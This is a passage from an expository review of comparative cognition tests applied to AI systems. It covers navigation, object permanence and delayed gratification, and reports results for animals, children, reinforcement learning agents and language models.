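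Two of the experiments are also much easier in their text versions. A rodent in the Morris water maze can't see the platform and has to remember where it is in relation to landmarks around the pool. In the text version, a symbol marks the platform on the map. Bugaud wrote a program that finds the symbol and the shortest path to it, and the program succeeded every time. The star maze also shows its goal. A language model may not identify the symbol as the goal at first, but once it does, it doesn't need spatial memory.

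The comparison between models is sounder than the comparison with rodents because all the models faced the same grids and prompt, but its result still depends on the settings.

### What happens when only the interface changes

Bugaud varied the settings for Qwen2.5-VL-7B without changing the model. It averaged 57.0% when it could see only its last exchange and 26.7% when it could see ten. It scored 51.9% when it could send up to four actions at a time and 20.0% when it could send up to 16, because it cannot correct a mistake partway through a sequence. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its score from 46.7% to 31.9%, and giving it worked examples lowered it to 29.6%. Bugaud suspects that the model copied the demonstrated route instead of adapting to a new task.

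The full range, from 20% to 57%, exaggerates the effect of the settings. Each average is based on 15 trials per experiment, and Bugaud warns that the estimates are noisy. The same model with the same default settings scored 31.1%, 45.9% and 46.7% in three runs, so the direction of the larger effects is more believable than their size.

Stronger models can need the opposite treatment. The clearest measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games unrelated to animals but posing a similar problem. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which published *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, found that people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%.

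By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to memory. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation grew past 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest messages.

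OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarized text instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their scores suggest, but the benchmark's organisers have since also found that the setup has a large effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two setups on games that are not public. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it selects. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one.

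The amount of reasoning mattered much more when the model had to manage its own notes. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. In the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting, even with reasoning turned off. At maximum effort in the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels.

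By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize's results table also lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

ARC Prize defends the standard setup because it treats every developer's model alike and supplies all the information a player needs. On this view, deciding what to write down is part of the ability being tested. OpenAI wants to know how well a model performs when people use it as its developer intended. Both are reasonable things to measure, but they need separate scores. Neither score shows how a model would cope outside games with consistent rules and a definite goal.

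### Giving a model a body

Animal experiments usually require the subject to move through a real space, and here too the interface has a large effect. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested models on a simulated four-legged robot. A ready-made controller handled the walking, so the model only had to choose a speed and direction. Several of the 11 tasks resemble animal experiments. In one, the robot must search for a red ball hidden behind obstacles. In another, it must find its way through a maze using its forward camera. In a third, it must follow coloured markers along a winding path, then return to the start after the markers have vanished.

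The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100 across all 11 tasks. Berman and colleagues then tried several aids. Adding a compass reading of the robot's heading raised the scores of every model they tested. Colouring the picture to show distances did not help. Replacing the robot's forward view with one from a camera behind and above the robot raised Claude Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 3.6. In separate tasks with a robot arm, giving Claude Mythos Preview a cursor that identified objects and measured their distance raised its success rate from 6% to 32%.

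These results suggest that many of the failures happened because the models lost track of their position and direction. The models in the 2024 Animal-AI study had no compass either. But a model that knows its position and direction may still be unable to plan a route. In another of the 11 tasks, Berman and colleagues showed each model a map of an L-shaped hallway and asked it to list every movement in advance, with no camera and no chance to correct mistakes. Most models struggled at first but improved after a few practice runs. On a longer course, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 completed a single trial, even after 20 practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a particular sequence and were not yet general planners.

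The team also asked xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast to walk a real robot to a table marked with a large blue X. The model detected the table's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot rushing at the door, but the researchers stopped it before it hit the door.

Models have improved quickly since Berman and colleagues published their results in July 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many tests of robot control into one index. In November, two language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, held the top two places on that index, ahead of every system built specifically to control robots.

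Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, a camera in its head and two three-fingered hands. Each model got five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout, which tested whether it had learned something more general than one sequence of movements. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

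Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra also made no mistakes in playing tunes on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting parts onto carts that arrived on a conveyor. But the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Artificial Analysis had told the models what to do in each case, so they did not fail for lack of a goal. A researcher who rebuilt a crow's stick-joining task on this robot would first need to check that the model could pick up the sticks.

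## Keeping track of hidden objects

Researchers have tested object permanence in infants, apes, dogs, horses and day-old chicks, usually by hiding something the subject wants and watching where it searches. The simpler explanation to rule out is usually that the subject is following a search rule, such as going to where it last saw the object.

### Ways of hiding an object

Piaget ranked infants by the kinds of hiding they could cope with. *Where's the cookie?*, a study of monkeys, gives 8 to 12 months as the usual age at which infants start to search for a completely hidden object. At this age, an infant who has found a toy at place A and then watches somebody hide it at place B typically still searches at A, which psychologists call the A-not-B error. This need not mean that the infant has forgotten the toy, since the infant may only be repeating a reach that worked.

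Between 12 and 18 months, children overcome this error and master visible displacement, in which the object moves from one hiding place to another while they watch. They master invisible displacement last, at 18 to 24 months. In this task, the experimenter puts the object in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the object there and then shows the child that the container is empty. The child never sees the object reach its final place and has to work out where it is.

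In the shell game, which animal researchers call a transposition task, the experimenter hides an object under one of several containers and then moves the containers. The table shows how three simple rules do on these tasks.

| Task | Search where the food was last time | Go to where the food disappeared | Follow the container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible displacement to a new place | Fails | Passes | Does not apply |
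| Invisible displacement, container comes out empty | Fails if the place is new | Fails | Fails |
| Shell game | Fails unless the right cup ends up there | Fails unless the right cup ends up there | Passes |

A subject that searches everywhere will pass all of these tests given enough time, so experimenters often end the trial after one choice.

The table also shows that two tasks with the same label can make different demands. Trösch, Flamand and colleagues (2020), in *Horses Solve Visible but Not Invisible Displacement Tasks*, tested invisible displacement with a transposition task. Their horses failed, although they could have passed by following the right container. In the standard version, a dog fails if it follows the container.

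### Why dogs seemed to lack object permanence

Early researchers concluded that dogs lacked object permanence because they did badly at invisible displacement, in which the dog has to imagine a movement it did not see. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, by Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, presents this as a warning to people who test AI, because the dogs were distracted by the container used to move the food and tracked it instead of the food. The paper cites a 2014 experiment by Corsin Müller and colleagues, who found that moving the food in a container made dogs do worse even at visible displacement. The container therefore makes the task harder even when no movement is hidden.

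The container can also make dogs seem better at tracking hidden objects than they are. Some dogs had passed invisible displacement tests in earlier experiments, but researchers later found that the dogs could have used the position of the empty container, or of the experimenter, to work out where to search.

*What do dogs know about hidden objects?* (2009) used a container that rotated to a new position with the object inside. A dog could pass by staring at the container the whole time, so the researchers made the dogs wait before searching, with a barrier blocking their view in one experiment and the lights off in another. Some dogs then did much worse, which suggests they had been relying on what they could see. Others did as well as before, and the researchers think these dogs probably had true object permanence.

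Later researchers have also measured surprise, which doesn't require the dog to search. In *Dogs’ expectations about occlusion events*, Völter, Tomašić and colleagues (2023) showed 14 pet dogs an animation of a ball rolling behind a narrow pole. The ball either came out on the other side or never reappeared. The dogs looked longer when it never reappeared, and their pupils grew larger. In another experiment, 17 dogs saw a ball roll behind two walls with a gap between them. They again reacted more strongly when the ball emerged from behind the second wall without appearing in the gap. A screen showed the events and an eye tracker recorded the reactions, so nobody could give the dogs cues as Clever Hans's questioners had done. In a third experiment with real objects, dogs explored the ball more after it had behaved impossibly.

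This is good evidence that dogs expect a ball to go on existing and to reappear when nothing is hiding it, but not that they can reconstruct an unseen move from one hiding place to another, which Völter and colleagues describe as still controversial. Early researchers were wrong to draw a conclusion about the first ability from a test that also required the second and included a distracting container.

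### Hidden food in Animal-AI

Level 8 of the Animal-AI testbed adapts these designs to a simulated arena by moving food out of sight. Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz describe a simple version for their four-legged agent. A piece of food starts at one side of a wall and moves behind it. Behind the wall, a barrier separates the side with the food from a side with a hole, so an agent that searches everywhere is likely to fall in. The food moves faster at higher difficulties, but an agent can still pass by going round the wall on the side where the food disappeared, so this is the same kind of test as visible displacement.

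Voudouris and colleagues later labelled level 8 "Object Permanence and Working Memory", since an agent that knows the food still exists can fail by forgetting where it went. Thirty tests are too few to tell whether an agent failed because it lacked object permanence or because it forgot. Members of the same group therefore built a larger set called O-PIAAGETS, short for "Object-Permanence In Animal-AI: GEneralisable Test Suites" and a reference to Piaget. It contains more than 13,000 tasks that require object permanence and more than 250,000 simpler ones that do not.

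Researchers have used three of its designs most. In the cup task, which comes from a test battery for primates, food drops behind one of three screens, and the agent has to climb the right ramp to get it. The agent gets only one choice because the ramps lead into enclosures it can't leave. In the grid task, the agent watches from a large ramp as food falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor, and then has to drop into the right one.

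The third design comes from an experiment on day-old chicks by Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara. The agent watches the food roll away, and in some versions the lights go out while the food is still midway between the two sides of the arena. In the dark, the food rolls behind a wall on one side. When the lights come back on, the agent has to infer where the food is, for example by noticing that only one of the walls is big enough to hide it.

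An agent can pass the cup and grid tasks by going to the place where the food disappeared, but that rule fails in the chick task when the lights go out too early. An agent can pass many of the chick tasks by heading behind the largest wall, but the three cup screens are equally wide and the grid has no walls. Neither rule alone, therefore, easily explains how an agent passes all three designs.

Each design also has controls that keep the layout but leave the food in view, by making the walls transparent, removing them or making the holes shallow. An agent that fails a control has a problem with ramps, steering or motivation, so its failure on the matching test is no evidence about object permanence.

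### What trained agents did on O-PIAAGETS

*Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten trained agents on 4,202 of these tasks. Five agents used PPO and five used Dreamer-v3, and the five versions of each differed in what they were trained on. The team also tested agents that acted at random and a hand-coded agent that approaches visible food, avoids danger and goes round walls, but has no memory. Thirty children aged 4 to 7 played 38 of the tests and a few of the easier tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that some of these subjects passed. "Hidden" tasks require object permanence, and "visible" tasks are their controls.

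| Subject | Basic tasks | Cup, visible | Cup, hidden | Grid, visible | Grid, hidden | Chick, visible | Chick, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 98.6 | 47.2 | 60.8 | 70.8 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 68.2 |
| Hand-coded agent | 98.5 | 41.8 | 11.5 | 58.0 | 3.9 | 68.4 | 48.6 |
| Random agents | 34.4 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| Dreamer 1 (practised basic tasks) | 80.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 44.2 | 3.7 | 12.9 | 6.7 |
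| Dreamer 3 (practised basic and all visible tasks) | 18.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 5.7 | 40.6 | 21.4 |
| Dreamer 4 (practised basic, some visible and some hidden tasks) | 11.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 20.8 | 5.7 | 26.6 | 25.4 |
| PPO 1 (practised basic tasks) | 75.2 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 28.3 | 0.0 | 11.6 | 0.0 |

The children did about as well when the food was hidden as when it was visible, which is expected of a subject with object permanence. Voudouris and colleagues conclude that no other subject showed robust evidence of it, though some columns support that conclusion much better than others.

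The cup results are weak evidence of whether the trained agents have object permanence, because they also failed nearly all the visible versions. Even the children passed the visible cup task less than half the time, although each child played only one visible cup test. The cup tests make up 1,512 of the 1,830 tests that require object permanence, so an average over all the tests would mostly reflect how well an agent handles ramps.

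The grid tasks are more informative. Dreamer 1 passed 44% of the visible versions and 4% of the hidden ones, without having practised either. The hand-coded agent, which certainly lacks object permanence, shows the same sharp drop. Dreamer 3's pass rate dropped further, from 70% to 6%, but it had practised all of the visible tasks and none of the hidden ones, so practice may explain part of the gap.

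In the chick task, Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4 scored 21% and 25% when the food was hidden, beating the random agents. An agent with no memory scored 49%, perhaps because it often came across the food by chance while going around walls. The two Dreamer scores can therefore be explained without object permanence.

More training could also hurt performance. Dreamer 5 trained the longest, for 10 million steps on all three kinds of task, but passed under 2% of the tasks overall. Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4 had lost much of the basic skill that Dreamer 1 still had. The result is therefore limited to these two algorithms with these training schedules, as the researchers acknowledge.

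### Working back from scores to abilities

Comparing hidden and visible versions of a task by eye works for a few agents and one or two abilities, but it becomes difficult when ramps, distance, memory and eyesight all vary at once. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) makes the comparison by calculation instead.

The researchers begin by labelling each task with its demands, such as how far away the food is, how small it is, how long it stays hidden and how many places it could be in. They then give the agent an unknown level of each ability, measured in the same units as the demand. Ability minus demand is called the margin, and a logistic curve converts the margin x into a probability:

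σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If an agent's memory ability is 3 seconds, for example, it has a 50% chance of remembering food hidden for 3 seconds. The chance is 73% after 2 seconds and 27% after 4.

The next step combines the abilities. Good eyesight can't make up for an inability to climb ramps, so the model multiplies the probabilities:

P(pass) = P(navigation) × P(eyesight) × P(permanence)

P(permanence) = σ(memory ability − seconds hidden) × σ(permanence ability − hiding places × seconds hidden)

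When nothing hides the food, P(permanence) is 1. The paper's appendix uses the longest hiding time, four seconds, for every task in the second bracket. P(navigation) also falls if the task contains ramps, platforms or dangerous floor that the agent handles badly, and it rises or falls if the agent tends to veer to one side. A noise term allows for some passes and failures that the abilities don't explain.

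The last step uses the model to infer the agent's abilities from its passes and failures. The calculation starts with a wide range of possible ability levels. It then works out how probable the agent's results would be under different combinations of abilities, and gives more weight to the combinations that make those results more probable. This is Bayesian inference, and "triangulation" means using several kinds of task to estimate one ability. The calculation produces an estimate of each ability with a range of uncertainty. It needs only one agent's results, whereas the usual methods for scoring human tests compare many test-takers.

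Burden and colleagues first tried a simpler version of the model, with only navigation and eyesight, on entrants to the 2019 Animal-AI competition. Two of them, Redstone Blockchain AI and jinrohs, passed 58% and 57% of 69 easy tasks. The model estimated that jinrohs was better at navigation, at 2.98 against 1.84 on a scale that runs to 5.3, and that Redstone Blockchain AI was better at seeing small food, at 1.55 against 1.02 on a scale that runs to 1.9. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the pass rates alone did not show these differences.

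### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that an agent must find hidden food at the end of a difficult route, and that success depends only on navigation and object permanence. Agent A is good at navigation, with a margin of +1, and poor at object permanence, with a margin of −1. The logistic curve converts these margins to success probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, so agent A passes 0.73 × 0.27, or about 20% of the time. Agent B has the margins reversed, so it also passes about 20% of the time, but its weakness is navigation.

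Every pass or failure is exactly as probable for A as for B, so repeating the task can't distinguish them, but two other tasks do.

| Task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden food, difficult route | 20% | 20% |
| Visible food, same difficult route | 73% | 27% |
| Hidden food, route so easy that both agents nearly always complete it | about 27% | about 73% |

A pass on the visible task is 2.7 times as probable for agent A as for agent B, and a failure is 2.7 times as probable for B as for A. Suppose an unknown agent, equally likely to be A or B, passes seven visible tasks out of ten. Three of the passes cancel the three failures, and each of the other four multiplies the odds by 2.7, which makes the odds about 55 to 1 that the agent is A. If the food is hidden nearby, an agent whose weakness is object permanence should keep failing, while one whose weakness is navigation should start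 to pass.

On these two tasks, an agent that only follows the rule "go to where the food disappeared" would match a subject with good object permanence in every row of the table. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs a task on which that rule gives the wrong answer, such as the chick task with the lights off.

### A blind trial on 30 invented agents

Nobody knows the true abilities of real agents, so nobody can check estimates of them. Burden and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing 30 agents. Each was a set of rules that gave the probability of passing each of 2,188 tasks from O-PIAAGETS, rather than a program that moved around the arena. One team of researchers invented the agents and generated their results, and a second team had to work out from the results alone what each agent was like.

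Of the 30 agents, five were reference agents, such as one that passed everything and one that passed half the tasks at random. Eleven "Achilles heel" agents had object permanence but some particular weakness. One, for example, passed 95% of tasks without dangerous floor but 10% of tasks with it. Twelve had object permanence in only some of the three designs. The remaining two were "fraudsters", which had no object permanence and went to where they had last seen the food.

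The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It identified all the reference agents and most of the Achilles heels. The agent with the dangerous-floor problem passed only 53% of the tasks overall. That score could easily have been mistaken for a sign of weak object permanence, but the model correctly identified the floor problem as the cause.

The model could also predict results on tasks it hadn't used. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. For the same agent, the model scored 0.067, while a prediction based only on the agent's average pass rate scored 0.250.

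The team wrongly concluded that both fraudsters had object permanence. One passed 99% of the tasks and the other 94%. Their last-seen rule fails only on some of the chick tasks, and only 36 of the 2,188 tasks were chick tasks with hidden food, so the few failures that distinguished the fraudsters from agents with object permanence had almost no influence on the result. Burden and colleagues suggest giving those tasks more weight when an agent does well on everything else. Another remedy would be to label every task by whether the last-seen rule would solve it.

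Missing labels caused other errors. One agent could find hidden food only in the cup task. The model had no label for task type, but the cup tasks were the only hidden-food tasks without platforms, so it inferred that the agent had trouble with platforms and poor object permanence. Another agent failed when the wall hiding the food was bright green. The model had no label for colour and wrongly inferred a slight weakness with dangerous floors.

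The trial is good evidence that the method can find a weakness someone anticipated. It is weaker evidence of how the method would perform in ordinary use, because both teams knew the tests well and real agents may fail in ways that don't correspond to abilities on a list. A missing label can also make the model confidently wrong, so a small uncertainty range doesn't guarantee that the explanation is right.

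### Shell games for models that watch video

By 2026, researchers were giving similar tests to language models that accept video. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, first examined the filmed cup games in an existing benchmark, the Perception Test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 80% on these games, but many of the clips showed cups that were transparent or looked different from one another, so a model could find the ball from a single frame. When Liu and Lee kept only the clips in which somebody moved three identical, opaque cups, the score fell to 31%, about what guessing would give.

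They then made 100 animated videos of about 12 seconds each, half with cups and half with face-down cards. The three objects looked identical and swapped places five times. Every existing model they tested scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Some models described swaps that never happened, then reasoned correctly from those swaps to the wrong cup.

Most models scored nearly perfectly when nobody moved the cups, but a single swap made scores drop sharply. Success without swaps is weak evidence of object permanence, because the model only has to report where the ball was shown at the start. The failures with swaps concern tracking, since a model may still treat the ball as being under one of the cups but choose the wrong one.

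Newer models did much better within months. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) used the same videos and added longer games. Some of its games were sets of still images, one for each swap. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would score 33%.

| Model | Cup video, 5 swaps | Cup video, 16 swaps | Still images, 50 swaps |
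|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, answering at once | 30 | 32 | 35 |
| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning first | 84 | 78 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning first | 96 | 34 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the task | 100 | 37 | 38 |
| RecurrentVLM, trained on the task | 100 | 91 | 99 |

GPT-6 Sol went from guessing to 84% when it could reason in text before answering, so a test that required an immediate answer would have missed this ability. Its 97% on the longest games may be due to the still images, which show each swap separately, so the model doesn't have to perceive motion.

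Reasoning helps because each swap has to be applied to the result of the one before. A model that answers immediately passes the video through a fixed number of layers. Ye and colleagues looked inside the trained Qwen model and found that it needed about one more attention layer for every two swaps and ran out of layers after about ten swaps. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap can start the next step from there. RecurrentVLM does something similar without text, by making the output of each attention layer available to the same layer when it processes later frames. It scored 84% on games of 100 swaps after training on games of at most 30.

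The shell game rewards following a cup, as the earlier table of rules showed. Tracking an object that is fully hidden is a separate problem, and so is tracking one carried inside something else. Shamsian, Kleinfeld and colleagues (2020) had already separated hidden objects from carried ones when they labelled videos for training AI trackers.

In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested both cases in V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that learns by predicting missing parts of videos. Their method resembles the experiments in which dogs watched a ball vanish. They made pairs of animated scenes that were identical except in a hidden region, where a ball was either still present or gone. They then checked whether the model's prediction for that region more closely resembled the version with the ball or the one without it.

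The middle-sized of three versions of the model predicted a scene with the ball in 92% of cases at the moment a moving ball disappeared, and in 0% about a quarter of a second later. When the ball had stopped before disappearing, the model predicted a scene with the ball in 41% of cases on average, while copying the last visible frame would have scored 97%. When a box closed over the ball, a separate check of the model's prediction found the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second.

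These figures depend on how much of the scene the model could see. When Xie and Alanwar also hid a random 90% of the surroundings, as in the model's original training, the middle-sized version kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds. A faint trace of the ball remained in the model's predictions even after they favored "gone". The scenes were simple animations, and Xie and Alanwar did not test the later V-JEPA 2.1.

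The same model scores 84.2% on IntPhys, a benchmark for identifying which of two videos shows a physically impossible event, often one involving hidden objects. Xie and Alanwar trained its predictor for 3,000 more steps on scenes in which a ball entered a box. The share of predictions that kept the ball in the box rose from 5% to 100%, and the IntPhys score rose to 93.3%. But extra training on scenes without containers also raised the IntPhys score, so a higher score alone does not show that the model has become better at keeping track of hidden objects.

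## Waiting for a larger reward

To earn a larger reward by waiting, a subject has to leave a smaller reward alone and act on something that hasn't happened yet. Researchers test this with three designs that make different demands on the subject.

### Single choices, sustained waiting and accumulation

In the simplest design, the subject chooses once between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and can't change its choice. In *Why wait?*, a comparison of how several sciences treat delay, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) note that pigeons, rats and monkeys tend to prefer the small immediate reward, even when waiting would bring them more food overall.

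In a test of sustained waiting, the small reward stays within reach, so the subject can give in at any moment. The best-known example is the marshmallow test, which the psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues developed at Stanford University around 1970. A child is left alone with one treat and gets two if they wait until the experimenter returns.

In an accumulation test, the experimenter keeps adding food until the subject takes some. Beran (2002) tested four chimpanzees and an orangutan this way in *Maintenance of Self-Imposed Delay of Gratification*, putting 20 pieces of chocolate into a bowl one at a time over one to three minutes. If an ape started eating, it got no more. All five usually waited for all 20 pieces.

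Dufour, Wascher and colleagues (2012) tested how long crows and ravens would wait for a better reward in *Corvids Can Decide if a Future Exchange Is Worth Waiting For*. Each bird received a piece of food that it could later exchange for something better if it hadn't eaten the first piece. The birds succeeded much less often as the delay grew, but the longest successful wait was 320 seconds. Some put the food on the ground or hid it while waiting, which may have made the wait easier.

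Cuttlefish can wait too. In *Cuttlefish Exert Self-Control in a Delay of Gratification Task*, Schnell, Boeckle and colleagues (2021) gave six cuttlefish a choice between a piece of prawn immediately and a live shrimp, which they preferred, after a delay. Both were visible behind transparent doors, and symbols on the doors showed whether each would open immediately, later or never. The longest wait each cuttlefish tolerated ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. They took the prawn when the symbol showed that the shrimp's door would never open, so they were not simply slow to eat.

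These times can't be used to rank the species by self-control, because the experiments used different designs and rewards. The kind of reward alone can change the result. In *Waiting for Better, Not for More*, Hillemann, Bugnyar and colleagues (2014) found that crows and ravens would wait for better food but not for a larger amount of the same food. A test that offered only larger amounts would have made these birds look incapable of waiting.

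### What else affects how long a subject waits

A subject that doubts the larger reward will come has little reason to wait for it. *Rational Snacking* (Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin, 2013) showed this with 28 young children. Before the marshmallow test, an experimenter promised each child better art supplies, then either brought them or came back without them and apologized. Children whose experimenter had kept the promise waited about 12 minutes on average, and nine of the 14 lasted the full 15 minutes. The other children waited about three minutes on average, and only one lasted the full time.

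Seeing the treats makes waiting harder. *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues, 2024) recounts a 1970 experiment by Mischel and Ebbe Ebbesen in which most of the children gave in when both rewards were in view, but about 75% waited when both were out of sight. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) describes later experiments in which children waited longer when they thought about a treat's shape rather than its taste.

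Animals can also learn patience through training. In 1978, James Mazur and Alexandra Logue gave pigeons a choice between a small and a large reward after the same delay, then gradually shortened the delay for the small one. These pigeons kept choosing the large reward more often than pigeons without that training. An animal's score therefore depends partly on what it has learned about similar situations.

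The marshmallow test became famous because early studies linked long waits at nursery school to better results in adolescence. Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018) checked this with a larger and more varied group in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*. Among children whose mothers had not completed college, each extra minute of waiting at age four was associated with school achievement about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at 15. This link was half the size of the original, and it shrank by two-thirds once the researchers controlled for family background, home environment and early cognitive ability. Links with behaviour at 15 were much smaller and rarely statistically significant. The test therefore has only modest predictive validity (how well its scores predict behaviour outside the test), even for the children it was designed for.

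### How the designer decides whether an agent waits

A child comes to the test with some degree of patience, but a reinforcement learning agent is only as patient as its designer makes it. Most such agents learn to maximise a discounted total of rewards, in which a reward T steps away counts for only g^T of its value. The designer picks the discount factor, g, a number between 0 and 1, before training. Tannira and Bettencourt say designers choose it mostly for computational convenience.

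Suppose the agent can take a reward S now or wait T steps for a larger reward L. Waiting is the better choice when

g^T × L > S

or, put another way, when g is greater than (S/L)^(1/T). If S is 1, L is 2 and T is 19, the threshold is about 0.964. With g at 0.99, the later reward is worth 1.65 now, so the agent should wait. With g at 0.95, it is worth only 0.75, so the agent should take the smaller one. Two agents with the same learning algorithm could therefore get opposite results, with each doing exactly what its designer had asked for.

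Coletta and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that could take one sweet or wait for two. It learned to wait every time. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.3, it learned to take the single sweet. If the second sweet arrives one step later, waiting is the better choice only when the discount factor is above 0.5, so the agent chose correctly in both cases.

A high discount factor does not guarantee success, because the agent must also find the larger reward during training. An untrained agent that chooses at random between taking the small reward and waiting must choose to wait 19 times in a row to reach the larger one, which happens about once in 524,000 attempts. An agent that takes the small reward may therefore have been given a low discount factor, or it may never have encountered the larger reward.

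The same formula can describe an external risk. Suppose that at every step the larger reward has a chance h of vanishing, leaving the subject with nothing. The chance that it is still available after T steps is (1 − h)^T, which affects the decision just as g^T does. In the example above, a 4% risk per step is enough to make the smaller reward the better choice. Tannira and Bettencourt argue that much apparent impatience is a reasonable response to such risks. But they also report that the risk of death alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times lower than those observed in people and animals, so other causes must matter too.

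### Waiting in the Animal-AI arena

Ten of the 30 tests at level 2 of the Animal-AI testbed concern delayed gratification. Green food is within easy reach, while gold food starts out of reach and rolls down a ramp or rails towards the agent. Because green food ends the episode, the agent can collect both only by waiting for the gold food and taking it first. Crosby and colleagues based these tests on Beran's experiment with apes.

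Under the scoring rules, waiting always earns a higher score, because the time penalty for a whole episode never exceeds the value of the smallest food. An agent's discount factor may change this. If each piece is worth one point and the discount factor is 0.99 per step, an agent should wait at most 68 steps to get two pieces instead of one immediately, even without the time penalty.

An agent can also fail because it does not predict that the gold food will roll within reach. The Animal-AI Olympics results page describes the category as requiring an understanding of the arena's physics. An ape watching a hand put chocolate in a bowl needs less understanding of physics.

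The competition results are weak evidence about patience. The hand-coded agent has no rule for waiting, yet it passed slightly more of these tests than did the entries that beat it overall, on average. An agent can evidently pass some of them without deliberately holding back, for example by being slow or by wandering off until the gold food arrives. A useful control would keep the layout but fix the gold food in place. An agent that waits because it expects the gold should then take the green food promptly, as the cuttlefish took the prawn.

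Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz rebuilt the task with a small piece of green food in front of the agent and a larger yellow piece on a pillar that slowly sinks, taking longer at higher difficulties. They also replaced the time penalty with a small reward at every step to encourage exploration. An agent in this version earns points just by prolonging the episode, so it could learn to leave the green food alone without expecting the yellow food.

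### The marshmallow test for language models

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) turned the marshmallow test into a series of text messages for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At each step, the model received the number of minutes that had passed and had to reply that it would either wait or eat the marshmallow. Eating ended the run. A model that waited 20 minutes got two marshmallows.

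The researchers varied three things. The model chose either alone or in a group where it could see the others' choices. Its instructions could include a persona, such as a child or a 75-year-old, and a level of craving for sweets. It also had a tool for asking itself questions before it answered, which it had to use in some runs and could choose to use in others.

The model took the early reward in 24.1% of 19,200 runs, about half of the time at the first decision. Bogdanov and colleagues ran the same experiment 84,540 times across eight models, including Gemini. They report an early-reward rate of 17.6%, but their count of 14,025 cases gives 16.6%. The Gemini runs appear to be the same in both papers, so the second paper tests whether the findings extend to other models and is not an independent replication.

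Both papers compare conditions using odds ratios. Among runs that have lasted to a given minute, the odds of eating are the chance of eating in that minute divided by the chance of not eating. A ratio above 1 means the first condition in the row made early eating more likely.

| Comparison | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Eight models together |
|---|---|---|
| Child persona vs adult | 66.3 | 8.65 |
| Senior persona vs adult | 7.55 | 5.60 |
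| Neutral about sweets vs craving them | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Compulsory self-questioning vs optional | 1.42 | 1.10 |
| Alone vs seeing peers | 0.78 | 0.99 |

Seeing peers made Gemini slightly more likely to stop waiting early, but it made no detectable difference across the eight models. Gemini lasted to the end in 76.3% of runs when it was alone and 75.4% when it could see others. Compulsory self-questioning lowered the share of runs that lasted to the end from 77.6% to 74.1%. Manakina and colleagues suggest that the questions may draw attention to the temptation, as thinking about the taste of a treat does for children, but they did not test this explanation.

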